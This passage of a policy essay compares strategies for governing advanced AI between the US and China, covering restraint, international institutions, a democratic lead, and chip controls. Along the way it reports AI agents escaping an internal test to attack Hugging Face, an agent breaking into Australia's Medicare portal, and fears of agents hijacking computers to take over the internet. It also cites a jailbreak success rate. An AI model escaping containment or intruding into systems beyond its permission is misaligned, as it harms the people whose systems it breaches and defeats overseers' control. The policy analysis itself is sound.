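Some writers have tried to win over supporters of Trump's "America First" policy, who often share restrainers' dislike of long wars and distant commitments. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) proposed that Trump strike an AI deal with China. They aren't strictly restrainers, because they want America to keep its lead. But they base the deal on both countries' interest in survival, whatever their political values.

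Brundage and Werner assume that China will inevitably develop very advanced AI, an assumption that usually favours racing. Export controls have slowed China, but they have also pushed companies such as DeepSeek to get more out of fewer chips. More compute also brings diminishing returns, so America can't rely on a larger supply to stay far ahead. Brundage and Werner therefore think America can't remain the only country with such systems.

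If they are right, the rough calculation favors racing too much, because it assumes that building first prevents the rival from building. If the rival builds anyway, America's risk of losing control adds to China's instead of replacing it. If each country independently has a 20% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 36%.

Brundage and Werner want the United States to assure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Feeling secure would give the party more room to take precautions. If it feared for its survival, it might neglect safety, move against Taiwan or put its whole AI industry behind one company. China could probably also build the power supply for an enormous data centre faster than America could.

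They think Trump might find this easier than a liberal internationalist would. Disputes over human rights and the international order have long complicated relations with China, and a president who cares less about them can bargain over one danger at a time. Brundage and Werner also see his remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understands loss of control. Rendall and colleagues quote a less encouraging later statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but in November 2026 he said that he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guardrails".

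Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, makes a more ambitious appeal in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He borrows former government official Mark Beall's distinction, made in testimony to Congress, between a race for ordinary AI applications and a race for superintelligence. Hausenloy argues that America should compete hard in applications such as drug discovery and even drone warfare, and make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. In the terms used above, this keeps b small, because a country that already has cures and productivity gains from ordinary AI has less to gain by taking the larger risk.

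Hausenloy expects hawks to object, and reports that Cruz said he would rather be turned into American paperclips than Chinese ones. The joke refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The calculation counts both outcomes as extinction, so Cruz's preference doesn't affect the result.

Other conservative writers put loss of control in moral or religious terms. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* calls the alignment problem "original sin in silicon" because machines could have superhuman abilities and still inherit their makers' flaws. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* describes a Washington speech titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary says that China's leaders don't want superintelligence but "fear they need it to compete", and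 that they might accept a deal. These arguments come from the right, not the restraint movement, but they show that someone can distrust international institutions and still want an agreement on superintelligence.

### Whether to distrust warnings about AI too

Restrainers are used to discounting alarming claims, and some may discount claims about AI too. The history of chip controls gives them a reason, since people concerned about AI risk helped shape the policy. Triolo traces the idea of controlling compute partly to AI alignment circles, where people first saw it as a way to prevent misuse in general and only later aimed it mainly at China. Transformer notes that Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the Biden administration's controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research groups that shaped the administration's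 thinking.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but later became a leading advocate of winning that race. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the same people have been promoting both the fear of an AI catastrophe and the fear of losing to China.

But the two fears rest on different evidence and support different policies. A company that wants fewer rules gains by making China look dangerous and its own products look safe. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack did the opposite, so it is hard to dismiss as lobbying.

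Fearon also raises a more philosophical doubt about defining something that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reply to someone who puts p near zero, but it doesn't support any particular value of p.

Restrainers should also usually prefer to wait if they are unsure how dangerous AI and China are, because a mistaken delay would be easier to correct than a mistaken race. America would lose some benefits and perhaps some of its lead if it waited because it overestimated the danger from AI, but it could lose control of an AI system it can't switch off if it raced because it overestimated the danger from China.

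Restrainers have a harder time deciding what to do about a country that won't wait. Hausenloy would have Trump threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the deal. A government might have to carry out that threat on uncertain intelligence about a programme hidden inside ordinary industry, which is very close to what restrainers think went wrong in Iraq. They could accept everything Hausenloy says about superintelligence and still refuse to attack. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that the race is mostly among American companies, the United States could start with those companies, whose laboratories it can inspect without risking a war.

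## Internationalism through institutions: treating AI risk as a problem no state can solve alone

The United States can inspect OpenAI's laboratories, but Australia can't, even though an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. For liberal internationalists, the basic problem is that governments control only the companies on their own territory, while an accident at an AI company in one country can hurt people anywhere. So even a country with good domestic rules is still exposed to other countries' mistakes.

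### Why each state does too little

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Suppose a precaution would cost a country $20 billion and make a serious AI accident one percentage point less likely. The accident would cost that country $1 trillion and the rest of the world $4 trillion. The precaution would reduce the country's own expected losses by only $10 billion, so the country won't pay for it, even though it would reduce expected losses for the world as a whole by $50 billion.

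Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Duncan Snidal, a leading theorist of international institutions. Their reasoning is liberal internationalist, though they don't call themselves that. They add that a government may hesitate to regulate for fear of making its own companies less competitive.

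Extinction is a slightly different case, because the country that caused it would be destroyed too and so already has a strong reason to be careful. But nearly 200 other countries would face the same risk, with no say in the decision and perhaps little share in the gains.

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984), a founding text of this approach, that institutions can help without overruling any government. Shared research helps governments agree on what the danger is, common standards define what counts as careful, and monitoring shows who is following them. Because the same governments keep dealing with one another, one that cheats can expect to face consequences later.

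In the rough calculation, monitoring lowers q, the chance that the rival builds if the country holds back, because the rival can see that the country is holding back. Standards lower r, the chance that the rival loses control, but they would presumably also lower p, the country's own risk of losing control. If p and r both fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and q stayed at 0.5, building first would be the better choice once d passed about 0.11, instead of 0.25. To keep the threshold at 0.25, the institution would also have to bring q down to about 0.31. Safety standards alone could make racing more tempting, so an institution needs some influence over whether countries build superintelligence as well as how.

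### Four bodies proposed in 2023

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for superintelligence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Ho and colleagues divided the work among four possible bodies.

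| Proposed body | Its job | Existing model | What governments have built since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess risks and benefits | The UN's climate science panel | The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, and perhaps monitor them | The aviation and nuclear agencies | A network of national safety institutes, with no power to enforce |
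| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy frontier AI and share access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Nothing comparable |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Some cooperation among the institutes, but no joint laboratory |

The Commission would be the easiest to join, since it would bring together experts from many countries without imposing rules on governments. But it would have trouble keeping up with AI. According to the Carnegie paper, the climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each round of assessments. The International AI Safety Report is much quicker, but even its February 2026 judgement on loss of control looked dated within months.

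The Governance Organization would ideally include every country with frontier AI companies, although a smaller group could start sooner. The mildest form of oversight would be self-reporting by members, as in the Paris climate agreement. The organization could also audit governments or send inspectors into large data centres. A country that refused to take part could lose access to AI technology or compute. Members could also refuse to import its AI, much as countries close their airspace to flights from places that the aviation agency hasn't certified. Ho and colleagues admit that it will be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

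The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies. It could offer access to its AI as a reward for accepting safety rules and shut out states likely to use the technology for war. It could also lower d, how bad a rival's success would be, because a country that fell behind would still have a powerful system to rely on. But an AI strong enough to protect the Collaborative's members would also be dangerous if someone stole or misused it.

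Ho and colleagues expect governments such as those of the US and UK to start the Safety Project with AI companies and civil society groups, and to admit others later. The project would give researchers compute and access to advanced models, under security rules meant to stop them from copying the models. Companies may still not want to share their most valuable property, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most dangerous systems.

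### Certifying countries

Robert Trager of Oxford University, one of Ho's co-authors, developed a version of the Governance Organization with a larger group in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their proposal, each government would license and supervise its own AI developers, and an International AI Organization would certify countries whose supervision met an international standard. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

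The scheme borrows from aviation and shipping. According to the Carnegie paper, the aviation agency audits governments and publishes the safety results, and all its members should ban an airline that breaks the rules. The shipping agency also audits governments, but it has almost no way to punish them. Trager and his co-authors wanted a penalty closer to aviation's.

Governments might accept this scheme more readily than they would accept foreign inspectors in their laboratories. But an auditor who examines a country's regulator may learn little about a project the regulator is helping to hide. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out a military programme to build superintelligence. And banning American goods made with AI would hurt most countries at least as much as it would hurt the United States.

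### Controlling chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, proposes checking companies and data centres directly. The proposal starts with domestic rules for any AI trained with more than a set amount of compute. An International AI Agency would then align those rules across countries. At first it would check that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, without learning what they were computing, and might eventually inspect data centres.

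A treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supports the IAEA. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The country could buy them again once it complied. Belfield thinks this would work because new chips quickly make old ones obsolete, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Many steps in chipmaking also depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. The treaty would affect less than 1% of high-end chips.

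Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and probably without China, because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Without China, the agency could do little to reassure Washington about Chinese plans. Unlike the export controls of 2024, the treaty would at least offer China a way to regain access to the chips if it accepted checks.

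Belfield treated President Biden's executive order on AI as a foundation for domestic rules, but President Trump rolled it back soon after taking office. Belfield also thought it highly likely that the United States would keep strengthening its export controls, but it has since let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. He acknowledges that his plan would make much less sense if developers learned to build frontier AI with far less compute.

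It could also take too long. He thinks these institutions may need years or decades, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model agreement on inspections.

### Many bodies instead of one

According to the Carnegie paper, the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. The paper predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and jobs and nobody in charge of them all. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, funds and networks of cities.

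The paper gives three reasons to expect the same for AI. One body can't easily assess the science, spread the benefits and regulate military uses all at once. Different problems also need different members, so a small group of capable countries can act where the whole UN would deadlock. Governments can also start with voluntary principles instead of waiting for treaties that the US Senate might never ratify.

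The paper also describes two drawbacks. The bodies may duplicate one another's work and leave gaps, and a country that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or set up its own. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by China and the G7 group of rich democracies could split technical standards. They also see a risk of "hollowness" in new mechanisms such as the UN's scientific panel.

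The regime complex has done well as a forecast, but it seems less suited to preventing loss of control. A gap in climate policy leads to some extra emissions, which other countries can partly make up for, but one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. The complex would need at least one body that covered every country able to build superintelligence.

### Why neither superpower accepts enforceable terms

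Governments have mostly built the parts that supply information. The summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and in Seoul in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their national safety institutes. The momentum had faded by the February 2025 meeting in Paris, which was called the "AI Action Summit". Simon Chesterman writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that it looked at times more like a trade fair than a meeting to restrain companies. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also found that the appetite for significant regulation had waned.

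*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, explains why neither superpower would accept an agreement that others could enforce. The United States hosts many of the leading companies, so it can regulate them itself and gains little by letting foreigners do it. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods, and better summits wouldn't change either country's position.

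That was in March 2026, before Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guardrails". But agreeing to work on guardrails is far short of agreeing on enforceable terms.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis may be needed to break the deadlock. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to tougher rules for banks. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines and giving safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency.

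This is sensible preparation for an accident that people survive. The attack on Hugging Face was one, and so far it has led to investigations and proposals but not a treaty. If the first accident large enough to change governments' minds is a full loss of control, it will come too late to learn from. A plan that depends on a crisis therefore works only if the danger grows gradually, which might not happen in an intelligence explosion.

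### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, is trying to get an agreement before such a crisis. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's year leading the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said people must always keep control.

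The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

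The second and third guardrails are close to what institutionalists recommend. Britain's AI Security Institute would supply much of the expertise. It is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other governments. Its resources are small compared with the industry's. When Britain set up the institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, and Chatham House estimates that major AI laboratories spend more than that in a week. The latest budget added £500 million, but that has to cover both the institute's testing and cyber defence.

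The first guardrail is harder because it calls for alignment and human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If the G20 took the guardrail literally, companies would have to stop building more powerful systems until someone found that proof, but they could carry on as before if it took the guardrail as an aspiration.

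Burnham hasn't named a penalty for breaking the compact. Ikenberry's criticism that members of the League of Nations had no clear incentive to cooperate would apply here too. The G20 has no permanent staff, and its presidency passes to another country every year, so Britain could quickly lose influence over whatever it negotiates.

Britain wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if the main worry is that strict rules at home would help foreign competitors. Belfield would pass domestic laws first, because countries that already regulate their own companies have something to harmonise. A British law would also show other governments what the guardrails mean in practice, and that Britain was willing to follow them.

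In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. He also co-wrote the Chatham House paper that explained why those two countries would resist.

### Whether institutions only reflect power

Mearsheimer would not expect the compact to matter much. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, and that the strongest states create them and follow their rules when it suits them.

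There is some historical support for his view. Chesterman discusses Waqar Zaidi's account of campaigners who tried to put aviation and atomic energy under international control between the 1920s and 1950. Some wanted an international air force to keep the peace. The UN Charter instead called for countries to negotiate agreements making some of their own forces available to the Security Council, but they never concluded any. Efforts to put the atomic bomb under international control also failed. More modest institutions survived, such as the agencies that now oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy.

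Belfield's treaty also relies on power, and a realist could reasonably call it an American export control with an international agency attached. The treaty could deny chips to a small country because the United States and its friends control the supply, but nobody could use it to discipline the United States.

Yet an institution can reflect power and still change what states do. If the United States and China both think that losing control of AI is likely, they may be in a trust dilemma. They then need good information about each other, which an institution can provide even if it can't punish them for ignoring it. If they think alignment is easy, they are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agency without real penalties would probably fail, as Mearsheimer expects.

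The scientific panels could therefore matter even though they can't order anyone to stop, because they might persuade both governments that p is high. They would need evidence that officials in both Washington and Beijing trusted, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that rivals still agree on what counts as evidence. Monitoring would also have to cover the projects that mattered, and the two countries would have to negotiate that.

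### Superintelligence as a constitutional problem

Most of these proposals are meant to stop countries from endangering one another. Deudney and Singh's "Bounding Superpowers" (2024) treats superintelligence as the kind of concentrated power that constitutions exist to restrain. Daniel Deudney set out the underlying theory in *Bounding Power* (2007), arguing that people need protection both from anarchy and from hierarchy, where nobody can stop their ruler. Republics try to avoid both by dividing power among institutions that can check one another.

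On this theory, solving alignment would remove only part of the danger. It would keep a superintelligence from escaping control and becoming a ruler nobody could check, but an obedient one could still make its owner such a ruler. The rough calculation leaves out this second danger because it treats the country's own safe success as no loss. If the chance of tyranny at home makes that success a tenth as bad as extinction, the threshold for building first in the first example (p = r = 0.2, q = 0.5) rises from d = 0.25 to d = 0.45.

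A constitutional approach would favour rules that stop any one person, company or government from acting alone. For example, several parties might have to approve a large training run, and Belfield mentions chips that could enforce that shared control. But the checks in existing constitutions work because judges, legislators and soldiers have roughly the same abilities as the leaders they restrain. A superintelligence might outwit all of them, so the checks would have to be in place before anyone built it. They would also have to apply to democracies, because a president with the only superintelligence might no longer need Congress, the courts or the voters.

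## Internationalism through a democratic lead: get ahead first, then negotiate

Some people who share liberal internationalists' aims think most of this institution-building should wait until democracies are clearly ahead in AI. They eventually want international rules for superintelligence, but they would get them by first winning the contest, as supporters of primacy recommend. The main writers in this branch don't call themselves liberal internationalists, but their reasoning is close to liberal internationalism because they care what kind of government wins, which Mearsheimer thinks makes no difference.

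The argument relies on three parts of the rough calculation. Its proponents think d, how bad the rival's success would be, is high because the rival is a dictatorship. They expect a lead to lower p, the country's own chance of losing control, because a country that is well ahead has time to slow down and work on safety. They also expect it to lower q, the chance that the rival builds, because a rival that can't win has reason to accept a deal.

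In the first example, where p and r were 0.2 and q was 0.5, building first was better only if d exceeded 0.25. If the leader uses its lead to halve p, and China's risk of losing control stays at 0.2, building first is better for any d above 0. Even someone who thought a Chinese superintelligence only slightly worse than an American one should then want America to build first. But if the leader doesn't use its lead for safety, p stays at 0.2 and d must still exceed 0.25.

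### From *Situational Awareness* to "pacing the frontier"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers could do decades of weapons development in that time.

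Aschenbrenner also worries about what a dictator could do at home. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but robots programmed to obey would not refuse, so superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes.

He thinks the length of the lead could decide whether people keep control. With a two-month lead, America would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying for six months or giving much of its compute to alignment research. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting non-proliferation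 and safety rules.

Later in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The members would secure their supply chains, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also share AI's benefits with any country that supported them, until even their adversaries did better by joining than by competing. This plan is closer to ordinary internationalism than Aschenbrenner's, because the coalition is meant to grow. But the essay is mainly about AI's benefits, and its strategy barely addresses loss of control. A few months later, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), Amodei acknowledged that the "unipolar world" he hoped chip controls would produce might be temporary.

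Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and its AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, China is only a few months behind and makes better use of what it has. Anthropic warns that a close race would press companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large lead.

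The paper also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, but it is only weak evidence about whether Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control of their AI.

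In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, and the heads of some competing companies responded favourably. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026, AI was helping to build its own successors, a process that could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". After the attack on Hugging Face, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

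Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

But Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reason, that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and could dominate democracies militarily if they succeeded. He was agreeing with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose warning Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In the calculation, this makes r higher than p. Yet the same essay says every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its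 own failure, which suggests that American companies aren't preventing those risks very well.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. But in May, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". Unless the lead has grown a great deal since then, a delay that long would exceed his own limit on delay.

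A country that slows down can't gain more time than its lead, even if it slows gradually, and if it uses the whole lead, it ends up level with its rival. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries have been moving at the same speed. If America halves its speed, China catches up after 12 months. In that time America makes the progress it would otherwise have made in six months, so it gains six months. If America slows to three-quarters of its old speed, China takes 24 months to catch up, and America again gains six months.

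This is why Anthropic cares so much about extending the lead from several months to 12 or 24, and why it wants stricter chip controls. *America First*, a newsletter essay that calls its own reasoning speculation, suggests another way to make the lead last longer. If Chinese companies depend on copying what American companies release, an American slowdown would slow China too. If America halved its speed and China's fell to three-quarters as a result, a six-month lead would last 24 months and give America 12 extra months.

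Anthropic's paper gives this idea some support. It says Chinese companies keep up partly through distillation, in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. But nobody seems to have measured how much of China's progress depends on this. *America First* also suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly while slowing their internal work much less. That might protect the lead, but it would do much less for safety, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

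It is also unclear how much a given delay would improve safety. If two extra years lowered p only from 0.2 to 0.18, the threshold for building first would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, a much smaller change than if p were halved.

### Whether the leader would spend it

No single company can use America's lead over China to slow its own development. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it long before a Chinese company did. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this, but competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on a pace. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think the government would have to remove that barrier and write the agreement into law. Otherwise, one major company could refuse to join and leave almost as much risk as before.

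The companies also have commercial reasons to keep the lead. In September 2026, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public, and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

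These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic has turned away some business because of that argument. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the US Senate, said it refused to serve firms whose majority owners were in a restricted country such as China, wherever the firms operated. But a company that profits from being ahead has good reason to delay giving up its lead.

People inside the industry disagree about whether it has given up any of its lead so far. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates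 the field". He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The better future in Anthropic's *2028* paper doesn't settle the question either. In it, America is 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". The lead would probably be shrinking if companies were using much of it for safety. Democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules, but nobody in the scenario delays a model.

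The most convincing evidence that a company was using its lead for safety would be if it found a problem with a more capable model it had ready and held the model back while a competitor went ahead. It would also help if the company moved a larger share of its compute to alignment research, or kept to a limit it had announced in advance. A bigger safety budget would be weaker evidence, because the budget for making models more capable might have grown just as fast.

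Outsiders would need to know what to measure. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague. Leicht and Singer note that companies haven't agreed on whether to define it by what models can do, by compute, or by how they divide their resources between current and new models. The evaluators that Anthropic has begun to bring in could check any of these.

### Whether strength would bring China to the table

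Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty before democracies have a lead is "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lead could be decisive, so each would be tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both sides with thousands of weapons, so neither could quickly overcome the other's arsenal by cheating.

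But Aschenbrenner's deal would come too late to avoid much of the risk of losing control, the danger that most concerns alignment researchers. America would offer it only once victory was clear, probably well into the intelligence explosion. An earlier deal could be more useful, but it would also weaken the case for building. If p and q were both 0.1, building first would not be the better choice at any value of d. Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss whether America should then stop too.

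He also points to America's offer to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, calling it "the only path that's been shown to work". Yet America's nuclear monopoly didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Both superpowers supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for Ferguson's plan, in which America and China together keep dangerous AI from everyone else. In the game model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the country behind less willing, which is another reason for doubt.

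China's first response to Amodei's plan was hostile. Its commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that America wants "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

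Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. If so, evidence about alignment would persuade China to negotiate, and America could share such evidence without being two years ahead.

Until then, a growing lead could provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", and the promise of non-interference is partly meant to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But China would have to trust America to keep that promise when no one could force it to any longer. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once America had achieved it, but China would have the most reason to attack just before then.

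### What a lead is worth

The argument also depends on a lead in AI turning into national power. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how America or China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. It concludes that AGI won't automatically bring dominance, because a country can fail to turn it into power.

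Amodei worries about AI-driven drones, but Bauschard objects, much as Fearon does, that a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained units to turn it into military power. China could have more drones even if its model were only second best.

AI might instead strengthen a country through its economy, which usually takes longer. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technologies and economic strength have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons. A country's power would then depend on how widely it uses AI. Anthropic partly agrees, since in the worse future it describes, China's models are still slightly behind but Beijing gains by adopting them faster.

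A lead could also grow by itself if better AI brought in more money and compute, which then produced still better AI. A RAND report on when temporary leads become lasting ones warns that governments may overreact to a lead that would have disappeared anyway, or fail to notice one that is becoming permanent.

"Lead" can therefore mean several things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, and *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like. It would be more useful to measure how long a rival needs to match, or defend against, a particular ability that could do serious harm. America might then be two years ahead in finding software flaws but behind in making drones.

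How quickly AI turns into power affects how much time democracies can spend on safety. If it happens slowly, being a few months behind would do little harm, and America could slow down by more than its lead. Amodei's limit makes sense only if falling slightly behind could be disastrous.

Bauschard's deeper objection is that if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and geography unimportant, the country that built it might not still control it. Amodei's answer is that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. That is reasonable, since a powerful system could also be well aligned. But the more powerful the system is, the more certain its developers would need to be that it is aligned, and they might need more time than the lead allows.

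### Keeping the lead, and keeping it in check

Theft could erase much of the lead at once. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the most important methods for building AGI in a one-hour call. If China stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions. So he wants American laboratories to tighten their security drastically. That would also help with alignment, because a laboratory can't switch off a stolen copy. But tighter security would make it harder for outsiders to see whether a company was using its lead for safety, which makes evaluators with inside access more important.

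A democracy's lead in AI could be dangerous at home even if nobody can steal it. Jones (2026), writing for the research blog Failure-First, objects that "Democracies do not become democratically accountable merely by owning the frontier compute." Aschenbrenner's own warning about robots that never refuse an order also applies to an American president. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitutional tradition will be enough to guard against this danger.

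Amodei has proposed more specific protections. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists accountability rules for autonomous weapons, a ban on using them domestically, and an end to the loophole that lets governments buy personal data for mass surveillance.

Countries outside the coalition would have even less protection. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a danger on the scale Amodei describes needs a body with wider membership and the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei could reply that such a body would have little power over China unless democracies were strong. But if the democracies agreed to join only after they had won, it would have little power over them too.

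## Chip controls and safety rules: what each school would have a government do alone

A government can decide alone which chips its companies may sell abroad and which precautions they must take at home. American officials have argued over both questions since 2022 and changed policy on both.

### How the chip controls reached their present form

A company that wants to export advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on how fast it calculates. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, because nearly all of them depend on American technology. BIS has usually applied a "presumption of denial" to China, meaning it refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant one.

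The Biden administration introduced the controls on chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025, just before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The administration also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits, then let sales resume. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them.

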